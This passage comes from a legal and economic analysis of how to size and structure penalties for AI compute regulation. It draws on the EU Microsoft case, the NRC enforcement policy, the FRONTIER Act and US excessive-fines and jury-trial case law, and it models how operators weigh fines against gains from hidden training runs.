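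Periodic penalty payments are therefore better suited to ending a company's refusal of an inspection than to punishing a hidden run. The Office knows at once that a company has refused, so the daily rate only has to make continued refusal more expensive than allowing the inspection.

Five percent of Operator B's daily turnover is about $13,700. At that rate, B could refuse an inspection for a century before the payments reached $500 million. Article 75c sets no minimum amount in euros to make up for low sales, and a compute law that copied it would need one.

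Before the Office decides that a company has broken the law, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the decision must allow a reasonable time to comply. These steps can take months, during which no daily charge accrues for the underlying breach. The company can also offer commitments during this period, which the Office can make binding. The Office has five years to act on an infringement, starting when the infringement ends if it is continuing.

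### What Microsoft paid

The European Commission has long had a similar power in competition cases, also capped at 5 percent of average daily turnover. Its longest contest over such payments was with Microsoft. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position and ordered it to provide, on reasonable terms, the technical information that rival server software needed to work with Windows computers.

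In November 2005 the Commission decided that Microsoft had not obeyed and threatened it with up to €2 million a day from December 15. Microsoft's revenue in its previous financial year was $39.8 billion, or $109 million a day, so the legal maximum was about $5.5 million a day, more than twice the threatened rate. In July 2006 the Commission found that the technical documents were still incomplete. It charged €1.5 million a day for 187 days, €280.5 million in all, and raised the threatened rate to €3 million a day.

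The dispute then moved to the price. Microsoft had asked competitors to pay 2.98 percent of their product revenue for the information. It cut the rate in May 2007, then replaced it with a single payment of €10,000 on October 22. In February 2008 the Commission imposed a further €899 million penalty for the 488 days before that change, when Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices. An EU court reduced the penalty to €860 million in 2012, partly because the Commission had earlier allowed Microsoft to keep some restrictions while its appeal was pending.

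The daily payments came to €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine, yet Microsoft took nearly two years to comply after the Commission first threatened them. The Commission charged under €2 million a day, less than 2 percent of the company's daily sales. Microsoft changed its price five weeks after losing its appeal against the 2004 decision, so losing in court may have influenced it as much as the payments did, and we can't separate the two effects from one case. If the Commission charged Operator A the same share of its sales, A would pay at most about $2.7 million a day, half of what it gains each day from training.

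The case also shows how hard it can be to tell when a company has complied. Microsoft delivered thousands of pages of documents, and the Commission and its technical adviser had to judge whether a competitor could use them. It is easy to tell whether an operator has let inspectors into a building, and an operator told to stop a training run can show that the chips are idle. But an order to "improve security" is likely to lead to a dispute like Microsoft's, with the daily penalty adding up while the two sides argue over what would be enough.

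### When a company thinks the order is wrong

Regulators make mistakes, and daily penalties can make it too expensive for a company to prove them wrong. In 2007 Michael and Chantell Sackett filled part of a lot in Idaho with earth and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it. The agency refused them a hearing, and the lower courts held that they could not sue until the agency sued them. Meanwhile, by the government's account, they risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day, half for breaking the Clean Water Act and half for disobeying the order. Four years at that rate comes to about $110 million.

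In Sackett v. EPA (2012), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the couple could challenge the order immediately. (The 2023 case of the same name was about which wetlands the law protects.) The Court relied on the general statute that lets people sue federal agencies, and did not decide whether the Constitution required the same result. Congress can therefore try to bar immediate challenges in a new law, as long as it does so clearly.

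The FRONTIER Act does this temporarily. An emergency order takes effect when the Secretary of Commerce serves it on the developer, and it must include a timetable for compliance. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and share that evidence with the developer. This provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a 90-day final order, and can renew that order based on new findings.

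No court may review the provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that disobeys from the first day could owe $450 million by day 45, before any judge has considered whether the order was justified. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has to set a schedule within ten days. The developer must still obey the order while it sues, unless the court suspends it. It can argue that the final order was invalid only in its own suit, not in a lawsuit to collect the penalty.

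If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, then on a literal reading the developer never gets to contest the order's validity in court but may still owe penalties for disobeying it. The bill also does not specify what happens to penalties already accrued if a court later cancels the order.

The Supreme Court held in Ex parte Young (1908) that a state may not make penalties so heavy that nobody dares to test a law in court. A large AI developer would be harder to deter from suing than the Sacketts were, and it would wait weeks for a hearing, while they waited years. Under the Superfund law on toxic waste, a company that ignores a cleanup order pays daily fines only if a court finds that it acted willfully and without sufficient cause. A federal appeals court upheld that system in 2010, largely because of this requirement. The FRONTIER Act has no such defense,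 although its $10 million penalty is a maximum and a judge could fine a company much less if it had a serious argument.

Pausing the daily penalty during every challenge would be fairer to the company but would also reward it for filing weak appeals. If Operator A could go on training during a 40-day review without penalty, it would gain about $222 million from such an appeal. Letting the penalty accrue and cancelling it if the company wins avoids this, and EU law works in roughly this way. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the payments under Article 75c, and an appeal does not normally suspend them. In 2004, Microsoft asked the EU courts to suspend the Commission's order until they had decided its appeal, and they refused.

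Even that puts pressure on a company with a good case. A company that believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning faces an expected penalty of $135 million if it defies a $10 million-a-day order for 45 days. For an order to halt dangerous training, this pressure is intended, and a company that obeys can use most of its chips for other work during the appeal. An order to hand over secret designs is different, because a company that obeys cannot take the secrets back if it wins. For such orders, a legislature could let a court pause the daily charge if the company deposits the documents with the court, which would prevent the company from altering or destroying them during the appeal.

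### Cloud companies that help

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are also the part of the bill most likely to apply to a compute operator that doesn't train models itself. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and takes part in the forbidden work. A cloud company that kept hosting a suspended run after learning of the order could owe up to $10 million a day, separate from the developer's penalty.

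If the run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, the cloud company would earn $4.8 million a day in rent. The penalty is about twice that, so it deters the cloud company if the probability of detection is above 48 percent. The developer, however, gets most of its gain when the model is finished. If it receives the order ten days before the end of a run, it risks $100 million in penalties by finishing, against a gain of $500 million. The bill reduces this incentive because an order can forbid using the model as well as training it, and also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The developer would keep paying for as long as it used any of these models and the Secretary kept renewing the order. People who willfully break an order, or direct others to, also face up to ten years in prison, which may deter managers from finishing the run more than the fines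 do.

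## Grading violations by severity: the NRC's method

Under a daily cap, the regulator must still decide how much of the cap to charge for a particular violation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, fuel plants and users of radioactive material, has had a written method for this since 1980. The method does not apply to data centers, but a compute license would resemble a reactor license, since both aim to prevent rare accidents at a small number of large sites.

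In its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) describes three steps: identify the violation, assess how serious it is, and choose a response. The policy is guidance, so the Commission can depart from it in any given case. Its aims are to deter violations and to get licensees to find and fix their own problems quickly. The second aim explains why so many violations end without a fine. The NRC normally holds a licensee responsible for what its employees and contractors do. Under the same rule, an AI compute operator that hired another firm to run its machines would still be responsible for that firm's violations.

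### Four severity levels

The NRC sorts violations into four severity levels, from I (most serious) to IV. Its policy gives examples for 15 kinds of activity, and the examples below are for operating a reactor.

| Severity level | Actual or possible consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A safety system fails when an accident calls on it |
| II | Significant | The same system would have failed if an accident had called on it |
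| III | Moderate | The licensee does not shut down the reactor when its license conditions require it |
| IV | Less serious, but more than minor | The licensee lets the plant's safety report go out of date, and this affects safety |

Often only luck separates Level I from Level II. If two plants neglect the same pump, the violation is Level I at the plant that happens to need it and Level II at the other. Elsewhere, the policy reduces the role of luck by treating a case that very nearly met the criteria for a level as being at that level. Minor violations fall below Level IV. Licensees must correct them, but inspectors normally do not document them.

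The NRC considers four factors when it chooses a level, as well as how long the violation lasted.

- Actual consequences include a release of radiation, damage to the reactor core, or a security system that did not work when someone tested it in earnest.
- Potential consequences count if the violation created a credible path to an accident, even though none happened.
- Obstruction of the regulator covers false or missing information and changes made without the approval they needed. An accidental reporting failure can count too, because the NRC relies heavily on licensees' own records.
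- Willfulness means either a deliberate violation or careless disregard of the rules. The NRC looks at the rank of the people involved and at any economic advantage they gained.

The NRC typically considers a willful violation for Level III or above, even if the underlying breach was small. The level for a failure to report depends mainly on the matter that the licensee should have reported, and a late report may get a lower level than no report. The NRC normally does not cite a licensee for failing to report something the licensee did not know about, but it does cite one that knew the facts and did not realize it had to report them.

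### Base penalties

Each class of licensee has a base penalty. A Level I violation carries 100 percent of it, Level II 80 percent and Level III 50 percent. Level IV violations have no base penalty. The amounts under the August 2025 edition of the policy are as follows.

| Licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Makers of fuel from the most sensitive nuclear material | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
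| Other fuel makers, spent fuel storage sites, uranium mills | $90,000 | $72,000 | $45,000 |
| Test reactors, waste disposal sites, industrial radiographers | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Research reactors, hospitals, other small users | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

The classes mainly reflect the hazard and secondarily the ability to pay. Company size makes no difference within a class, so a utility with one reactor has the same base penalty as a utility with twenty. Under this model, CoreWeave would have the same base penalty as Amazon. The NRC does not want a penalty to put a licensee out of business or make it less able to operate safely. To stop an activity, it issues an order to suspend or revoke the license.

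Lost or abandoned radioactive material has its own penalty amounts, from $7,000 to $54,000, which come closest to the gain rule. A licensee that dumps the material saves roughly the cost of lawful disposal. The NRC set the amounts at about three times the average cost of lawful disposal, so the break-even probability is about 33 percent. In a particular case, the NRC can use three times the actual cost instead.

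### From the base penalty to the fine

The NRC next considers the licensee's record. If the violation was not willful and is the licensee's first at Level III in the past two years (or since the second-to-last inspection, if that is longer ago), the licensee pays nothing if it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. Otherwise, it pays the base penalty.

For all other violations at Levels I to III, the NRC also considers whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem.

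| Credit for finding the problem | Credit for correcting it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | Base |
| No | Yes | Base |
| No | No | Twice the base |

Under the NRC's method, finding and correcting a problem can eliminate the fine. EU data protection authorities also consider cooperation when they set a fine, but they treat it as one factor among many.

A licensee normally gets credit for finding a problem before it causes an accident or other event. If an event reveals the problem, the NRC considers how easy it was to discover and whether the licensee was already looking for it. If an inspector finds the problem, the licensee still gets credit if it could not reasonably have found it earlier. Credit for correction depends largely on whether the NRC had to push the licensee into a thorough fix. The licensee must also check its other sites for the same fault.

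In the last step, the NRC can raise or lower the result. It may raise the penalty for a repeated violation, a poor record, or a conscious decision to break the rules for profit. If a company deliberately operates without a license to save money, the penalty is normally up to three times the base, a limit that does not depend on how much the company gained.

The penalty for one violation may not exceed the legal maximum for a day, which is $372,240. This limit keeps the NRC from fully doubling penalties for the most serious violations at power reactors. Twice the Level III penalty is $360,000, which is under the limit. Twice the Level II penalty would be $576,000 and twice the Level I penalty $720,000, so the NRC has to cut both to $372,240. A reactor owner that neither found nor fixed a Level I violation therefore risks a penalty only $12,240 higher than an owner that did one or the other.

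The NRC can get past this limit by charging for each day of a continuing violation. It may do so if the licensee knew of a violation at Level III or above and had a clear chance to correct it but did not. It charges the base penalty for the first day and then a daily amount, which may be below the maximum, for some or all of the other days. NRC staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily penalties.

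In July 2025 the NRC proposed a $9,000 penalty against the aluminum maker Alcoa, half the $18,000 base for a small user. According to Van Ness Feldman's *NRC Proposes $9,000 Penalty for Violations Associated with the Safe Use*, Alcoa had no approved radiation safety officer, a Level III violation, and had not tested its sealed sources for leaks on time, a Level IV violation. In January the NRC (2025) had proposed the same penalty for Paramount Builders, which had used radioactive material for a purpose its license did not allow. That violation is the nearest equivalent to using licensed compute for an unlicensed training run.

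### The separate track for reactors

The NRC grades most violations at operating power reactors by color instead of severity level. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. These findings normally carry no fine unless there were actual consequences, but a worse color brings more inspections. The NRC still assigns severity levels to violations that were willful, obstructed its oversight or caused actual harm.

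Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. The other five each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. Even the top 90 each receive thousands of hours of inspection.

Extra inspection could work well for compute operators because it takes up their staff's time and raises the chance of detecting the next violation. But it requires enough inspectors. A regulator with a staff as small as that of the EU's AI Office could not threaten an operator with thousands of hours of inspection.

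### The 2026 revision and the 2025 record

The commissioners approved a revision of the policy in November 2025, and it took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026). The NRC's notice mentions new examples for several activities and a separate section on lost material, but no change to the four levels or their percentages. One passage of the old policy used the penalty amounts in force when the violation happened, while a note to its own table used those in force when the NRC assessed the penalty. *SECY-24-0009 Explained*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that the amounts in force at assessment now apply and that the commissioners authorized more flexibility in adjusting certain base penalties. In July the NRC updated the manual its staff use (*Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

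Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $100,000 per violation per day in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC now adjusts it for inflation each year, but did not in 2026. The autumn 2025 government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the October price index that the formula requires, and the White House budget office told all agencies to skip the adjustment. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) therefore leaves the maximum at $372,240.

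The NRC seldom comes near that figure. An "escalated" action responds to a violation at Level I, II or III, or to a reactor finding worse than green. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* counts 71 of them in 2025, with 23 against operating reactors, two against fuel facilities and 46 against users of nuclear material.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
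|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| With a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |

The 2024 total comes from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. In 2025 the average proposed fine was about $17,000, and no reactor owner faced one. In 56 of the 71 cases the NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine. The NRC considers this a good result, evidence that most licensees find and correct their own violations. The figures are also consistent with licensees hiding violations from the NRC, since those would not appear in the count.

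### Davis-Besse

The NRC's best-known fine followed the discovery of a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio owned by the utility FirstEnergy. In March 2002 workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only the thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly and depended on its emergency systems.

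In August 2001, the NRC had asked owners of similar plants to inspect for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in late March 2002. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they agreed to let it run until February 16. The NRC's inspector general later found that the staff had agreed largely to spare the company the expense of an earlier shutdown. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its past inspections of the lid.

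In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then, and FirstEnergy paid it that year. The legal maximum was then a little over $100,000 per violation per day, so the NRC had to charge for many days of the violation to reach that sum. The next year FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

| Cost to FirstEnergy | Amount |
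|---|---|
| NRC fine | $5.45 million |
| Payment to avoid prosecution | $28 million |
| Repairs and replacement electricity | about $600 million |

The shutdown and repairs cost about 110 times as much as the fine. FirstEnergy had sales of about $12 billion a year, so the fine equaled about four hours of sales. A reactor owner's main financial reason to maintain its plant is therefore the risk of having to close it.

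Some of that cost would have arisen without any regulator, because the reactor could not run with a hole in its lid. But FirstEnergy installed a replacement lid within the first year, and the plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC would not allow a restart until it was satisfied that the company had fixed other equipment and changed how its managers handled safety. The NRC's control over the restart probably cost the company far more than the fine did, although the accounts do not separate that cost from what the company would have spent anyway.

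Exposure to a $600 million loss did not lead FirstEnergy to inspect sooner. The company did not expect to find a hole, so it compared the cost of an early shutdown with a risk it thought was small. A large penalty does little to deter a company that does not believe it is breaking the rules. Inspections would probably have worked better than a larger fine.

Unlike the hole in the lid, an unlicensed training run leaves the equipment in working order, so a compute operator can go straight on to its next job unless the regulator has the power to stop it. If a regulator suspended Operator A's license and all of its sales stopped, A would lose $137 million a day, and after four days its losses would exceed its $500 million gain. The real loss would be smaller, because A would save some costs and might make up some sales later.

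### An illustrative scale for compute violations

The scale below illustrates how the NRC's four severity levels could apply to a compute license. No government has proposed it. The dollar amounts are the NRC's base penalties for a power reactor.

| Level | Violations by a compute operator | Base penalty at NRC rates |
|---|---|---|
| I | Training on after a stop order; an unlicensed run whose model then causes serious harm | $360,000 |
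| II | Hiding an oversized run with false logs; keeping inspectors out; theft of a frontier model's weights through neglected security | $288,000 |
| III | Exceeding the licensed limit without reporting it; neglected security that no thief has used | $180,000 |
| IV | A late or incomplete report that hides nothing else | None |

Operator A trained above its limit for 90 days and did not report it, which is a Level III violation. If A's managers knew about the limit and went ahead anyway, the violation was willful, and the regulator could raise it to Level II.

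Suppose first that the regulator cannot prove intent and that A has a clean record. Under the NRC's steps, A pays nothing if it corrects the problem promptly, even though the regulator found the run. By then the run is over, so "correction" might mean only a new approval procedure and some staff training, and A would keep the model and the $500 million. To prevent this, the law would have to define correction to include deleting the model, or at least not using it until the regulator has reviewed it.

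If the regulator proves intent and places the run at Level II, A gets no credit for finding the violation, because it did not report the run. If A deletes the model, it pays the base penalty of $288,000. If it keeps the model, the doubled penalty exceeds the legal maximum, so A pays $372,240. By charging the maximum for all 90 days, the regulator can reach about $33.5 million, or six hours of A's sales. At that penalty, the chance of detection would have to be almost 1,500 percent for A to break even. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the NRC's daily maximum would have to be about 60 times higher to deter A.

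Raising all the amounts by the same factor would not be enough, because the NRC's levels are too close together. Suppose the base penalty were $2.5 billion for Level I, which makes it $2 billion for Level II and $1.25 billion for Level III. At the detection rates used earlier, the expected penalty is $500 million for an unreported run (Level III, 40 percent) but only $200 million for a disguised one (Level II, 10 percent). An operator planning to break the limit would then be better off falsifying its logs as well. To remove that incentive, the Level II penalty would have to be about four times the Level III penalty, but on the NRC's scale it is only 1.6 times as large.

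A more serious violation also does not always need a larger fine. Defying a stop order is the most serious violation but one of the easiest to detect, so it needs a smaller fine than a hidden run at Level II. A compute law could use the levels to grade seriousness and set a separate penalty for concealment.

### Grading harm without accident data

The NRC can grade potential harm at reactors because engineers know well how reactors fail. For many findings, they estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is rated green, and an increase of more than one in ten thousand is rated red. The estimates rest on decades of records about pumps, valves and power failures. They can still be far off, but two engineers using the same records usually reach similar numbers.

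Nobody has comparable records for training runs. One expert might estimate that Operator A's run added a one in a million chance of a disaster, and another might estimate one in a thousand. On the NRC's reactor scale, the first estimate is at the border between green and white, and the second is red. The operator would hire the expert with the lower estimate, and the penalty would depend on which expert the judge believed.

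One remedy is to grade by facts that a regulator can measure, as the NRC also does. Exceeding a safety limit in a reactor's license is a Level I violation, and no one has to estimate how close the plant came to an accident. A compute law could set levels by how far a run exceeded its limit, how long it lasted, and whether the operator had tested the model for dangerous abilities. For example, a run up to twice the limit could be Level III and a larger one Level II. The boundaries would be somewhat arbitrary, and operators would try to stay just below them. The NRC's near-miss rule would help, since a run at 1.98 times the limit would count as if it had reached the boundary.

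Incident records could later improve the boundaries between severity levels. A regulator would need data like the more than 80 losses of control that California's complaint against OpenAI describes. Companies will supply such records only if reporting an incident doesn't cost them too much, which is the main argument for giving them credit for doing so.

### Credit for reporting oneself

Generous credit suits the NRC's usual cases. Alcoa could not have saved much by going without a radiation safety officer, so a prompt correction removes most of what it gained. The regulator learns of problems it would otherwise have missed, and the company avoids a fine that would have been small anyway.

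An operator that gains $500 million could plan to use the same credit. It could finish the run, have its own auditors "discover" it, report it, and promise new controls. Under the normal steps, it would receive credit for finding and correcting the violation and owe nothing. The NRC could still use its discretion to fine a company that deliberately broke the rules for profit, but it would need evidence of intent, most of which the company would hold.

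An operator could also wait to report a hidden run until the regulator seemed close to finding it, for example after hearing that inspectors were comparing its electricity use with its reported jobs. The NRC has a rule for the related problem of inaccurate information. It generally takes no action over the original error if the licensee corrects it before the agency has relied on the information or raised a question about it. A compute law could set the same deadline for reporting hidden runs and give no credit once the regulator had asked about the site.

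The NRC's method also has a gap because it considers only the past two years of enforcement. An operator that makes one very large run every three years might have a clean record each time, even if it committed a violation during the previous run. Counting violations from the operator's last three or four large runs, however far apart they were, would fix this.

The most important protection is to make the operator give up the gain in every case and let the credit reduce only the fine. Suppose Operator A has finished a hidden run. If it reports the run, it loses the $500 million gain but pays no fine. If it stays silent, it has a 25 percent chance of being detected, in which case it loses the gain and pays the fine.

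| Fine if caught | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $375 million | $500 million | Silence |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Equal |
| $2 billion | $625 million | $500 million | Reporting |

When the law takes back the gain from a run, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile is the same as the fine needed to deter the run. If the fine is below $1.5 billion, operators have a reason to break the rule and then keep quiet about it, even if the regulator waives the fine for those who report. A regulator can offer much more generous terms for a security lapse or a missed report that earned the operator nothing, because there is no gain to protect and the regulator needs the information.

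## Legal limits on the size of a penalty

If a hidden training run would gain an operator $500 million and has a 10 percent chance of being detected, only a fine above $5 billion would deter the operator. A legislature can write that figure into a statute, but a court may refuse to enforce it. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines and gives companies a right to a jury in many penalty cases. In the EU, fines must be proportionate, and judges can recalculate them.

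### The Excessive Fines Clause

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines without defining them. The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the report that federal law requires for amounts above $10,000. Federal law called for him to forfeit all of it. The Court held 5–4 that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense, and that this forfeiture was. According to the Congressional Research Service, it mattered that the money was lawful and that Bajakajian's only crime was failing to report it. The test gives legislatures a lot of room, because the Court rejected any requirement that a fine match the offense exactly.

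An operator could compare itself to Bajakajian if it filed a late report about a run within its limit, but not if it hid an oversized run, because the oversized run is itself illegal.

In August 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied the test to a company that had withheld information. Nassau County needs income figures from commercial landlords to assess property taxes. It used to fine landlords $500 for not reporting, and about 20 percent still refused. In 2013 it replaced the flat fine with one of 0.25 to 0.75 percent of the property's market value, and it later fined the owner of a large shopping mall $4.75 million for two missing years. The court upheld the fine after weighing the nature of the offense, whether the law was aimed at people like the offender, the maximum fine available, and the harm, according to FindLaw's *The Retail Property Trust v.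 Nassau County Department of Assessment*. The owner had knowingly ignored the law for years.

The court also held that the Clause protects corporations, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. It reasoned that a company can pay a fine just as a person can, and that its shareholders bear the loss. One of the three judges would have left the question open. The Colorado Supreme Court reached the same conclusion as the majority in 2019. A compute regulator should therefore expect operators to invoke the Clause.

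Government lawyers sometimes argue that a civil penalty is not a "fine". Appeals courts disagree about whether this is true of penalties for failing to report foreign bank accounts. The First Circuit accepted the argument in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit rejected it, and in June 2026 it sent a $2.3 million penalty back to a lower court to decide whether the amount was excessive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Excessiveness of CEO's $2.3 Million Tax Penalty Must be Reviewed* (2026). A similar appeal over a $437,564 penalty is before the Ninth Circuit. The Institute for Justice's *US v Tuncay Saydam Opening Brief* (2026), written for the man who owes the penalty, argues that the trial judge should not have deferred to an agency's calculation of the amount. A compute regulator that based its fines on its own estimate of the chance of detecting a violation would face the same objection.

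Courts also disagree about how to measure the gravity of an offense. Kenneth Jouppi, a pilot, loaded about three cases of a customer's beer onto his plane for a flight to an Alaskan community that bans alcohol. Alaska's Supreme Court let the state take the plane, worth about $95,000, because of the damage alcohol does in rural Alaska. In July 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether judges should look at what the defendant did or at the offense in the abstract (Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Standard for Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge*, 2026). Jones Day expects a ruling by July 2027. Most federal appeals courts give substantial weight to the defendant's actual conduct, while the Eleventh Circuit looks more at the type of offense and the penalties the legislature has authorized (Riker Danzig's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive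 Fine*).

The answer matters a great deal for compute. If judges consider unlicensed training in general, hardly any fine looks too large, because such training risks a catastrophe. But a large fine is harder to justify if they look only at what Operator A did, which was to break a limit and gain $500 million without hurting anyone.

The Supreme Court also has not decided whether the offender's wealth counts. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought courts had to adjust a fine to the offender's means, according to the Cato Institute's *8th Amendment Clause Was Crafted for Common Folks*. On that view, Operator A would have little basis to challenge a $5 billion fine, which is 10 percent of its annual sales, but Operator B, with annual sales of $100 million, would have a strong case against the same fine.

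### Large totals from small violations

Cases under the False Claims Act are the best evidence of how judges treat many small penalties added together. Anyone who bills the US government falsely owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. In a Texas case, the minimum penalties came to nearly $300 million, about a hundred times the loss, because the jury had found more than 20,000 false claims. The judge cut them to roughly $8 million, or $378.18 per claim, according to the law firm Sidley.

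A Pennsylvania judge reached the opposite result in August 2025 and upheld a $289.9 million judgment against the pharmacy company CVS Caremark, as Sidley's *Court Refuses to Reduce $290 Million FCA Judgment* (2025) describes. Of that total, $285 million was three times a loss of $95 million, and the penalties per claim added less than $5 million. The two rulings are easy to reconcile if judges compare the total with the damage. An unlicensed training run usually causes no measurable loss, so the operator's gain is the obvious substitute. A fine of $5 billion is ten times Operator A's gain, which is a large multiple but far below a hundred.

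Counting rules could produce much worse ratios for paperwork violations. At New York's rates, the missing quarterly report in the earlier example could bring a penalty of up to $598 million. A judge would probably reduce that sum, even for a very rich company.

Daily penalties may be safer. The Colorado case concerned a motel owner who had gone years without insurance for injured workers and owed $841,200 in daily fines. The court held that judges should weigh each day's fine against that day's violation, not only the total. Under that approach, if training above a limit gained an operator $5.6 million a day, a penalty of $22 million a day would be about four times the gain however long the run lasted.

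### When a jury has to decide

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal lawsuits over money. It determines who can impose a fine and how quickly the government can collect it, but it does not set a maximum amount.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined an investment adviser and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing inside the agency. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury. The main reason was that the fine was meant to punish or deter, and not just to restore what someone lost, and traditionally only courts of law could order such a payment. The second reason was that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud, which judges and juries have handled for centuries. A compute penalty based on the gain and the detection probability is also meant to deter, so the main reason applies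 to it directly.

Phone companies then used *Jarkesy* against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2024 the FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both paid and appealed. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine, and the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's. On June 4, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026).

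They did so because an FCC fine does not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest, punish a company for leaving the fine unpaid, or hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which ignores the FCC's findings. The carriers objected that if they didn't pay, they would have to wait, with the accusations unresolved, for a trial that might never come. The Court answered that criminal defendants face harder choices when they decide whether to plead guilty. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury but would have refunded the money, because the carriers had believed that they had to pay.

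A compute regulator may therefore announce a fine on its own authority and accept voluntary payment, but it can't force a company to pay unless one of the exceptions discussed below applies.

The FCC's arrangement weakens fines as a deterrent. If the Justice Department sues after five years, the trial takes two more, and the operator's money earns 10 percent a year, a $2 billion fine costs about $1.03 billion in today's terms. For a gain of $500 million, the break-even probability rises from 25 to 49 percent. The Justice Department may also decide not to sue, which lowers the detection probability. The department had not issued a formal policy on such cases, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' commentary on the ruling, *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*.

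The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests ways to avoid these problems. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits instead of relying on the Justice Department. It could also let a company choose between a cheaper agency hearing and a jury trial. A daily charge for defying a stop order should survive a court challenge as long as a jury can decide whether the company defied it, but a daily charge for not paying the fine would recreate the problem in Jarkesy. The Supreme Court held in Tull v. United States (1987) that a judge may set the amount of a penalty once the jury has decided liability.

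### Licenses and safety codes

Jarkesy left an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress can let an agency decide without a jury. They include taxes, immigration, foreign commerce, public lands, and benefits such as pensions and patents. An operator gets its compute license from the government and accepts the conditions attached, so a regulator could argue that a fine for breaking them falls under this exception.

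The argument is weak for money. Showalter argues in *Jarkesy and Gravitational Pull* that the doctrine historically depended on what the government takes, not why, and that the government could not take established property without a court. On this view, a regulator might suspend a license by its own order, but it would need a court to take money from the operator's account, because that money is ordinary property. AT&T and Verizon also hold FCC licenses, but the Supreme Court relied on the later jury trial in their case, not on the licenses. Congress could require operators to give up the jury as a condition of the license, but courts would probably scrutinize that condition, because they stop the government from pressuring people into surrendering constitutional rights.

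A public-safety statute has a better chance of letting an agency impose fines without a jury. In Atlas Roofing (1977) the Supreme Court allowed such fines for unsafe workplaces. In Jarkesy the Court distinguished that case because the workplace rules resembled a building code and had no counterpart in the common law. One rule, for example, set the slope of a trench wall at 90 degrees in solid rock and 26 degrees in loose sand. A limit on computing operations, a filing deadline or a requirement to install power meters resembles these rules. A penalty for a false report is more likely to require a jury because it resembles a fraud claim. So is a penalty for failing to keep "adequate" security, which resembles a negligence claim. The Fifth Circuit took that view of the carriers' duty to protect location data.

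Building a penalty system on Atlas Roofing would be risky, though. The Jarkesy majority declined to say whether later cases had overruled it, and Justice Gorsuch's concurrence "buries Atlas Roofing even deeper", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Penalties for renting computing power to forbidden foreign customers may be more secure, because the Court still lists foreign commerce among the exceptions to the jury right. For other penalties, it is safer to write a fresh jury trial into the statute. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so New York's office can charge large developers $1,000 a day without a jury trial, though state constitutions have their own jury rights.

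### Proportionality and review in the EU

The European Commission can fine companies without a jury or a prior lawsuit. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this way of imposing fines in 2011, in a case about the drug maker Menarini, because a court could later review every aspect of the decision.

Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines on model providers to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The European Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offense. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a Hungarian rule was disproportionate because it imposed the same 100,000-forint fine on truckers for any error in their driving records, however small.

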